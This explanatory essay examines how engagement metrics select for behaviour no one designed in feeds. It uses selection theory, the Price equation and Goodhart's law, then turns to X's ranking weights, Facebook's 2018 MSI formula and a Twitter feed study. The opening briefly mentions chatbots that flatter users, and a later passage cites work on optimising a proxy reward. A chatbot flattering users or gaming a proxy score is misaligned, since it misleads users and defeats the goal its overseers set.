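# How engagement metrics select for AI behaviour that no one designed

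## What it means for a metric to select behaviour

An engagement metric measures how often people click, comment, share or come back to an online product, or how long they stay. Companies that run social media feeds, video sites and chatbots use these metrics to decide which posts to show, which features to keep and which version of a program to release, so whatever raises the metrics tends to spread. Some of what spreads is behaviour that nobody specified, and critics blame this process for clickbait, hostile political posts, compulsive scrolling and, more recently, chatbots that flatter their users.

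Most of the evidence concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the core of such a system as a prediction. For each candidate post the program estimates how likely this particular user is to engage with it, and then it sorts the posts by that estimate. (Real feeds also give a comment a different weight from a like.)

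Most companies want clicks only as a means to advertising revenue and users who return next month. Nobody can trace next month's revenue back to the choice to show one person one post, but a click comes back at once, and the program gets some such signal for every post it shows. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company cares about. Developers know this, and their choice of proxy matters a good deal. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. Clickbait thumbnails, including sexualised images, became ubiquitous. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, so it presumably had not wanted the thumbnails.

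### Lewontin's three conditions

The word "select" comes from biology, and biologists have a fairly exact account of when it applies. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: the members of a population differ (variation), the differences affect how much each member contributes to the next generation (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in that contribution (inheritance). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea.

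Lewontin deliberately stated the conditions for selection in general terms. He named no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on by cultural copying as well as by genes. He also didn't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

Posts in a feed vary, and ranking gives some of them far more exposure than others. Inheritance is less obvious, since a post has no offspring. But creators imitate what did well, including their own past successes, and a ranking program that learned from yesterday's clicks will promote similar posts today. This is enough for inheritance, which, as Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, requires only some resemblance between one iteration and the next, not reproduction in the ordinary sense.

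The same conditions can hold at several levels of one system at once.

| Level | What varies | What carries over | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | Tone, subject, image, length | Reshares, imitation, a ranking program that favours similar posts | Engagement, predicted and actual |
| Creators | Style, topics, volume of output | A creator's habits, and rivals who copy them | Audience and income |
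| Model parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a ranking program or chatbot) | Possible settings of those numbers | Each training step starts from the result of the last | The score used in training |
| Product versions | Features, layouts, notification rules | The next version builds on the winner | A/B tests, which compare two versions on randomly chosen live users |
| Companies | Products and business models | Firms keep their own methods and borrow from rivals | Users, revenue, investment |

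Two rows of the table need a caveat, because ordinary training has no population of competing models. It adjusts one set of numbers a little at a time. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that this process and natural selection share a mathematical form. In both, the change in the numbers is a push towards better performance, rescaled by a matrix, plus a bias term and some noise. In a population, the matrix records how traits vary and vary together, while for a single model, other measures of the problem's curvature take its place. Frank states that this form is a way of describing change, not an empirical hypothesis. It therefore justifies using the same vocabulary for both processes, but does not predict what any given model will learn.

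Hendrycks's example is fair, even though companies are few and change for many reasons besides selection. TikTok's rivals saw its success and began to push short clips on their own users. He uses such cases to make a much larger argument, that natural selection will shape AI systems in general. Lewontin's caution applies here too. In 1970 he found a great deal of theory about selection above and below the level of the individual organism, but almost no direct verification of it. Selection can act at any level that meets the three conditions, but how strongly it acts has to be measured.

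Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes gene variants in house mice that get into more than their share of successful sperm, although a mouse with two copies dies or is sterile. Where the effect is sterility, a small population dies out if the variant takes over. Selection among sperm favours the variant, but selection among mice and among populations works against it. Something similar happened at Facebook, where, according to Narayanan, more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

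### The Price equation, and a feed with some hostile posts in it

How fast does a favoured trait spread? George Price left an engineering job at IBM at 44 to work on evolutionary genetics, and Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, published a short formula that answers the question for one step. In its simple form it is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $\bar{z}$ is its average in the population, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that average over one round. Fitness $w$ is how much each member contributes to the next round, and $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$ is positive when members with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, and zero when fitness and the trait have no linear relation.

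The formula isn't specific to genes. Price applied it to students whose chance of passing a course depends on their IQ. If no one's IQ changes during the course, the formula gives how much higher the average IQ is among those who finish than among those who enter.

Suppose 10% of the posts shown in a feed are hostile, hostile posts earn 1.5 times the engagement of other posts, and each round's exposure is proportional to engagement in the previous round. Let $z$ be 1 for a hostile post and 0 for any other, so that $\bar{z}$ is the hostile share. Average fitness is $0.1 \times 1.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.05$. The covariance is the average of $wz$ minus the product of the two averages, $0.15 - 0.105 = 0.045$. Dividing by 1.05 gives the change in the hostile share, a rise of 4.3 percentage points, from 10% to 14.3%.

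Repeat the step and the share goes to 20%, 27%, 36% and, after the fifth round, about 46%. (A quicker way to get there: the ratio of hostile to other posts starts at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies it by 1.5.)

This feed has no rule about hostility. If posts with a blue border had the same advantage, the feed would fill with blue borders. The company would see average engagement per view climb from 1.05 to 1.23, a gain of 17%, so by its own metric the product would have steadily improved.

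The factor of 1.5 is invented, and the example leaves out a good deal even if one grants it. Most obviously it assumes perfect inheritance, in that every place a hostile post earns goes to another hostile post. The full equation, which Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, derives in a few lines, has a second term for what happens in transmission:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

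Suppose creators copy imperfectly, so that only eight in ten of the places that hostile posts earn go to hostile posts in the next round. The share of hostile posts then rises to 11.4% after one round and eventually levels off at 40%. At seven in ten, the second term is $-0.045$ and cancels the first, so the share stays at 10%. Lewontin's three conditions all hold in this case without changing the share, which is a small correction to his 1985 claim that they are "necessary as well as sufficient" (quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*).

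The calculation also leaves out saturation. Readers who see twenty hostile posts a day may react less to each one than readers who see only one. The equation gives the next average but, as Frank's 1995 paper explains, not the information needed to apply it again. The one-round figure therefore follows from the set-up, but the five-round figure also assumes that the advantage stays at 1.5. If the advantage shrank to nothing by the time the share reached 30%, the rise would stop there.

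Some users will then leave. The equation uses only averages and shares, so it does not measure changes in the total. If about 15% of users left over those five rounds, total engagement would return to where it started, even though engagement per view would still be 17% higher.

Finally, a moderation rule that cut the exposure of hostile posts by a third would cancel their advantage, since two thirds of 1.5 is 1. Real networks may respond less smoothly. In a simulation of posts that spread by resharing, Narayanan found that lowering the chance of seeing a post by 10% made almost no difference to its reach, whereas lowering it by 20% cut its reach to a tenth. He concludes that small interventions can have abrupt effects, and stresses that the specific numbers don't matter.

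### Goodhart's law

So far the hostile posts are only a side effect. Whether they are a failure depends on what the metric was supposed to stand for. The usual reference here is Goodhart's law, whose popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts, central banks in several countries had adopted monetary measures as targets, and in most cases the relationship between the chosen measure and inflation then broke down.

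As a slogan this is too strong, because plenty of targets work tolerably well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when it holds in a very simple model. Write the measure as the goal plus an error,

$$M = G + \xi$$

and suppose someone keeps only the options with the highest $M$. An option can get into that top group because $G$ is high or because $\xi$ is high. The stricter the cut, the more it matters which of the two produces the more extreme values. If the errors follow the familiar bell curve, extreme errors are rare, and the link between measure and goal among the top options fades very slowly. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones turn up now and then, the top group fills with options that owe their place to error. Past some point more selection does nothing for the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang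 call the weak form of the law. In the strong form it does harm: among the highest scorers, a higher score goes with a worse result.

For heavy-tailed errors, the paper suggests a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, which most people would consider excellent, selecting anything much narrower than the top half may backfire. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, the limit is much looser, and by the paper's formula a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to select one option in a billion safely. A feed that narrows everything on a platform to a few hundred candidates and shows the best of those is extremely selective, so whether it can safely rely on engagement depends heavily on which kind of error engagement has.

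It is not settled whether selecting for engagement harms the underlying goal. Views are lopsided. Narayanan cites a 2022 finding that a TikTok account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one. But this describes only the measure, and the extra views might go to videos that people value more. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) lists the study of such tails in real applications as future work. It also adds a benign case, in which the measure gradually stops discriminating among the top options while the goal keeps rising, so harm is only one of several possible outcomes.

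A metric can also fail in a second way, which the statistical model leaves out by treating the options as fixed. On a platform, people make new options. Once thumbnails decided who got clicks on YouTube, uploaders had a reason to make thumbnails that earned clicks and nothing else, and their efforts increased the error in the proxy.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of systems that learn from a numerical reward, measures the damage from optimising a proxy as the drop in true reward from its peak to its level once the proxy is fully optimised. Stopping at the peak would prevent this drop, but finding the peak requires measuring the true reward, and people usually adopt a proxy because they lack that measurement.

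### Undesigned, knowingly kept, intended

People who say that an algorithm "is designed to make us angry" may mean that anger spread because it raised a metric, though no one specified anger as a goal; that the company found out and left the algorithm alone; or that the company set out to make people angry. Each claim needs different evidence, and proving the first does not establish the third.

Narayanan's essay has a good example of undesigned behaviour in the advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus beneath news articles. He thinks they are almost certainly a product of click-through optimisation rather than malice: so few people click on any advertisement that if one viewer in a thousand clicks on a revolting one, perhaps out of morbid curiosity, the system records a success and ignores everyone who recoiled. To support the claim that a metric selected for a trait no one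 designed, one would want specifications and code with no term for the trait, and a record of the trait rising after engineers changed the metric and falling after they reversed the change.

For the claim that a company knew and carried on, the evidence is a dated internal finding together with a decision that came after it. Facebook supplies a case. In early 2021 it trained models, using surveys of its users, to tell posts that were "good for the world" from posts that were "bad for the world", and found that posts with higher reach were more likely to be bad. Its first model suppressed objectionable content successfully, but people opened the app less often. Facebook then deployed a weaker version. Whatever the origin of those posts, from that moment the company had a tested remedy and knew its price. (It did deploy something, so "kept" is a matter of degree.)

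Showing that a company intended a behaviour requires more evidence, such as a pre-launch document that names the behaviour as a goal or a launch test that the product could pass only by producing it. By Narayanan's account, feeds' reliance on quick, automatic reactions meets this standard, since designers openly pursue it under the name "frictionless design". It also helps to ask whether the company would keep the behaviour if it stopped raising the metric. If Facebook would have dropped divisive posts as soon as they stopped raising engagement, it tolerated division for the sake of the engagement it intended.

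Whether a behaviour is intended can differ between the people involved and change over time. Advertisers have since learned to exploit the appeal of gross pictures, so they now use them deliberately, even if the advertising network never meant to favour them. People can also design the procedure that produces a trait without designing the trait itself. Narayanan attributes to Facebook's engineers a general belief that the system should be neutral between kinds of content and that data are the best guide. If so, leaving out any rule about hostility was itself a decision.

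Outsiders mostly see only what a feed shows. That can't distinguish the three claims, because the hostile share in the worked example would rise along the same curve whether the company was ignorant, indifferent or pleased. The companies hold the evidence that could. As of March 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company examined the effects of its own algorithms, and much of what he could say about Facebook came from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

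## How a feed scores posts, and what Facebook's 2018 formula rewarded

Each time someone opens the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter), a program builds that person's feed from scratch. Outsiders can follow its steps because X publishes much of the code. Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's formula comes from the Haugen documents, which reached the press in 2021. Those documents also show what code can't: what employees learned after Facebook changed the formula's weights, and what managers did about it.

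### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

The program first gathers candidates, the posts it might show. The version that Twitter published in 2023 fetched roughly 1,500 for each request, about half of them from accounts the user followed, according to a reconstruction in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). X has since replaced much of that system. In *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) examines the code that X released in August 2026. One component now fetches recent posts from followed accounts. Two others search the rest of the platform, and the main one, Phoenix, narrows millions of posts to a small set. The program then drops duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

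For each remaining post, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of a long list of actions, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it, copying its link, lingering on it or reporting it. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies chatbots. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the description that accompanies the code, traces it to Grok-1, a language model the company had released earlier.

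The program multiplies each probability by a ranking weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a)$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible actions, $P(a)$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $a$ on this post, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. The program then sorts the posts by score. The order matters because people stop scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites Instagram's report that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

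X published the list of actions and the weighted sum in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026) and added the working weights in August. The table applies some of those weights to two posts, using invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight | Chance, calm post | Points | Chance, quarrelsome post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.100 |
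| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.010 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.25% | −0.108 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.003% | −0.007 |
| **Score** | | | **0.051** | | **0.030** |

The calm post ranks first, although the quarrelsome one is five times as likely to draw a reply. But X's earlier published code gave replies a weight of 13.5. If that number goes in the second row and everything else stays the same, including the users and their habits, the calm post scores 0.085 and the quarrelsome one scores 0.200, so the order reverses.

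The large negative numbers misled a lot of readers in August. Dividing 234 by 0.5 suggests that one report cancels 468 likes, and people began to repeat this as soon as the code was out. X added a correction the next day. The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will do something, and have nothing to do with how many people have already done it. According to X, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The report term therefore takes away, on average, less than half of what the like term adds. So a weight reflects how rare an action is as well as how much the company cares about it, and nobody can read the company's values straight off the list. (The figure in Antipov's headline needs the same care. Copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like, but it may also be much rarer.)

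X adjusts the scores before showing the feed. According to Antipov, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account. Repeated posts by one author lose half their score at each appearance, down to a minimum of a quarter of the original. X also moves similar posts apart and raises some posts from small accounts to about the 15th or 16th position. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the 2025 version, describes a second round of filtering after the ranking, then a final stage that mixes in advertisements.

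Other feeds score posts the same way but count different actions. According to the Knight essay, the evidence available in 2023 suggested that TikTok combined likes, comments and play time, and treated watching a video to the end as a strong signal. People finish short videos more often than long ones, which may be why clips under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after it lifted its length limit.

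Engineers propose new weights for the formula, and the company ships those that improve its chosen metrics in an A/B test. The company therefore selects twice, using scores to choose posts and A/B tests to choose how to score them. X's published settings show signs of this testing, because some depend on which experimental group a user is in.

### How far to trust X's code

Platforms change these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in a commentary on the 2023 release. Twitter had already updated its file once by then. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December 2026, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of a chatbot, reports that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. He presents this as a growing penalty, but it may have shrunk relative to likes. He puts the weight of a like at 0.708, whereas Antipov found 0.5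 in the August code. If both are right, one "not interested" offset 86 likes in August and 79 in December, though Mick notes that the December figure had risen from 75 in the last week.

Mick also found labels for posts that solicit replies, with a description saying that the program ignores predicted replies when it ranks them. He couldn't confirm that X had turned this on, because the final setting isn't in the public code. If it is on, X has decided that replies are a poor proxy when the author solicited them. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that X was also adding models that predict how long someone will look at a post and whether they will read to the end, but X had not disclosed how much these predictions count.

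Other parts of the system remain private. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, on the grounds that spammers would exploit them. X let outside specialists review the code before its release, but several commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that no outsider can check whether the live site runs the published version. The code is therefore good evidence of how engineers at X build a score, but weaker evidence of what any user saw on a given day.

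Facebook's current system is harder to describe because Meta's announcement includes no weights. *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) mentions likes, comments and viewing among "thousands of other signals", and announces that users can now type what they want to see more or less of. The only actual numbers available for Facebook are older, leaked ones.

### The decline that Facebook wanted to stop

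Facebook's likes, comments and reshares fell through 2017. People had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing the company tried had helped, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on the leaked documents. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they came to suspect that video and other professional content had crowded out posts from friends.

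In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would prioritize interaction between friends and family. He cited research that passively consuming content was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Internally, staff also gave a business reason. In a training video, one employee said Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

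These motives don't conflict. If people do leave a product that is bad for them, a company can help both its users and its metrics with the same change, provided it picks a good proxy.

### How staff chose the weights

The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and engineers had little more than a month to set its weights. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's report for CNN, quotes an internal note of 21 December 2017 in which employees asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment in that time.

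They began by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback people found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many also placed little value on having a post reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

The staff then looked at experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. From these they predicted how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. This was a sensible way to address the decline in posting, but it also means that the weights partly measured how well an interaction kept the person who wrote a post posting more. The researcher Jenna Burrell pointed out to CNN that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of the posts or comments.

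The note gave these as the final values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz give 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Metz's figure of 15 comes from the note that set the final weights, so it is probably the better one for the launch.)

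A comment, message or share was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", roughly words, so a hostile comment such as "You people make me sick" qualified. Messages and shares also qualified if they had a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a factor based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Facebook began weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes in 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, because posts with many reactions tended to keep users engaged. "Angry" reactions counted as much as "love" reactions.

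### A post with fewer interactions and a higher score

Suppose one post gets 200 likes and 10 emoji reactions. At the launch values it earns

$$200 \times 1 + 10 \times 5 = 250$$

A second post gets 40 likes, 60 angry reactions and 20 plain reshares:

$$40 \times 1 + 60 \times 5 + 20 \times 5 = 440$$

The second post scores much higher than the first, although it has only 120 interactions and the first has 210. Half of the second post's interactions are angry reactions, which alone add 300 points.

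These counts record reactions that have already happened, but a feed has to rank posts before the viewer reacts, so it uses predictions. If 1,000 similar people had seen each post, a model that learned from them would predict a 20% chance that the next such person would like the first post and a 1% chance that they would react to it, for a score of 0.25. The second post would score 0.44. Because the model predicts anger from past angry reactions, the feed shows a post that has angered people to those most likely to be angry at it.

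The formula has no term specifically for anger. Facebook wanted a stronger signal than a like and got one, but people can react strongly to a post without being glad they saw it.

### What BuzzFeed and the political parties told Facebook

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while the company's pieces on self-care and animals did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

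The launch values make his complaint plausible. If every one of those comments had five different words, they would earn 480,000 points before any discount for strangers. The shares, if all were plain ones, would earn another 65,000, so comments would make up 88% of the total. A furious comment earned six times as many points as the angry emoji, which was the focus of press coverage in 2021. A kind comment of the same length earned as many points as the furious one.

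Peretti had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own staff also looked into the question. In November 2018 an employee found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This doesn't prove that the anger drew the clicks, since a post that more people see will collect more of both. The employee still wrote that Facebook's financial incentives did not appear "to be aligned with our mission".

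Political parties made similar complaints, which two Facebook researchers collected in an April 2019 report. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India told the researchers much the same, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

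The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and a party that has turned nasty has an obvious reason to blame someone else. But the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and parties in several countries described the same incentive. The risk consultancy Constella Intelligence measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Although this figure was measured rather than estimated, it is weaker evidence than the parties' accounts, because the period starts before Facebook changed its formula and Spaniards had other reasons to be angry.

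Critics of the change had different complaints. Republican officials met Facebook executives in June 2018 to protest against it, and Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former digital strategist, later called it a cover for reducing conservative video.

### Reshares, anger and the company's other numbers

Facebook's own researchers traced much of the damage to reshares. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote in memos that Hagey and Horwitz quote. A part of the ranking called "downstream MSI" made this worse by raising a post in a user's feed if the program predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank higher for one user partly because the program expected other people to argue about it.

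Before Facebook gave reactions a fivefold weight, an employee asked whether doing so would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarised the Post's reporting. This correlation doesn't show why people produced such material, but it was enough to show that the weight boosted it.

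Meanwhile, the formula was working as Facebook had intended. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz describes a 2019 note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose during 2018. These can both be true because the feed is only part of the platform.

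When data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. Content from close connections was an exception, since users found it more meaningful and it was more trustworthy, but according to one memo, the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

The gains were uneven and didn't last, even by the company's usual measures. By April 2018 MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased how often people opened Facebook.

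### Which fixes Facebook adopted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, and early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health information cut the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

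Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she wrote that he was open to testing it but didn't think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That sentence explains much of why the behaviour persisted. Facebook used MSI to choose which posts to promote, and MSI was also one of the numbers that decided whether a change could launch. A fix that worked by removing comments and reshares from angry threads would show up in the test as a loss. To pass, it had to reduce the harm without noticeably reducing MSI.

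The usual alternative to changing the formula was demotion, in which Facebook halved the score of a post that its systems flagged as bad. This was usually enough, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion still put a post at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Cutting the exposure of hostile posts by a third removed their advantage in the previous section's invented feed, but halving an enormous score may not reduce a post's exposure at all. These enormous scores also suggest that the distribution of scores had the heavy tail that makes strict selection on a proxy risky, though nobody has published that distribution.

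The weight of the angry reaction was easier to cut. In December 2019 Facebook still weighted all reactions equally. It later cut "angry" from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 staff announced that the weight would drop to zero around 1 October. In the worked example above, the first cut lowers the angry post's score from 440 to 230, just below the score of the post with 200 likes. The second lowers it to 140.

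According to a July 2020 proposal, before settling on zero, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, but were just as active. So the weight had been promoting unpleasant posts for years without, as far as the company could tell, keeping anyone on the site. By contrast, when Facebook suppressed posts that were "bad for the world", people opened the app less often. Evidently some harmful material increases engagement and some doesn't, and only testing can distinguish the two.

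The reports give no effect sizes, so the drop in misinformation could be large or barely detectable. Facebook also planned the cut to the angry weight for that October alongside other changes, including new weights for other reactions and filters for deleted and single-character comments. Unless the data scientists tested the cut separately, some of the improvement may have come from the other changes.

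In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. The tests resembled the broad change Zuckerberg had declined nearly a year and a half earlier.

### Facebook's reply, and what the memos can prove

Facebook's own researchers had claimed that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and political parties had noticed. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, who pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. His point is fair, but it doesn't address the researchers' narrower claim.

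Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding the point when he said that any optimisation will get "exploited or taken advantage of", and that the company had an integrity team to deal with that. He said the company made the 2021 change because the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since Facebook had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. She added that the company had done considerable research and had run three tests on a subset of users before launch, with the formula at different strengths. The company told the Post that it was still working to reduce content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

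If comments and shares already counted before 2018, as the spokeswoman said, and the reaction weight dates from 2017, the 2018 change strengthened an existing incentive rather than creating one. A comparison of Facebook before and after January 2018 would then understate the overall effect of engagement ranking.

The memos are strong evidence about the company itself. They show what the weights were, that staff reported specific harms from 2018 on, and that managers adopted some remedies and declined at least one, citing engagement. For downstream MSI outside civic and health content, this comes close to proving that Facebook knowingly kept the behaviour, although the evidence for Zuckerberg's view is Stepanov's summary of a meeting. The memos are not evidence that anyone set out to make people angry. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped to bring people closer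 together and had not understood how the change might backfire.

The internal documents are much weaker evidence about the world outside Facebook. Employees wrote them for colleagues, often to argue for a change, and nobody selected them as a fair sample of what Facebook knew. Journalists then chose passages from redacted copies. For the most important results, those of the A/B tests, the coverage mostly gives only the direction of the effect, without its size or a margin of error. A test on a subset of users also can't capture the effect that the political parties described, because a party writes the same posts for everyone. If its posts became nastier, users in the comparison group got them too.

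## Which posts engagement ranking favours, and whether users want them

Facebook's employees noticed in 2018 that posts with more negative comments also got more clicks. Outside researchers have found a similar pattern in what people share. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) reported that users are substantially more likely to share posts about their political opponents, and that mentioning opponents predicts sharing much better than emotional language does.

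Neither finding shows what ranking adds, because someone who follows angry accounts will see and share angry posts even in a chronological feed. A researcher has to compare the posts that ranking selects for a person with the posts that person would have seen without it. The person might still prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow, so the researcher also has to ask them whether they want the posts that ranking selects.

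### What Twitter's ranking added to 806 feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied which tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking favours and whether users want to see them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for small paid tasks and had them install a browser extension. The extension hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets the ranking had picked for each person. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including how angry its author seemed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

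The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

| Measure | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
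| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets in the chronological feed, 52% expressed anger and 38% expressed hostility towards the other side. In the ranked feed, the figures were 62% and 46%. So the people these users followed were already posting many angry political tweets, and the ranked feed showed a higher proportion of them.

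Twitter's ranked feed left people slightly happier, but also slightly angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because Twitter tests its rankings for their effect on whether users return.

The last two rows are the most relevant to what users want. Twitter's own experiments showed that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, which a company would normally take as a sign that they prefer it. When asked, participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Their overall preference must therefore have come from the non-political tweets.

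The comparison probably understates the influence of ranking, because ranking also affects the chronological feed. People follow accounts they first saw in the ranked feed, and authors may have learned to write for it. However, the views of the two political sides are reactions to single tweets, so they are weak evidence of lasting attitudes.

### The same tweets, ranked by what people said they wanted

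The researchers built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten and broke ties at random. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody used the resulting feed.

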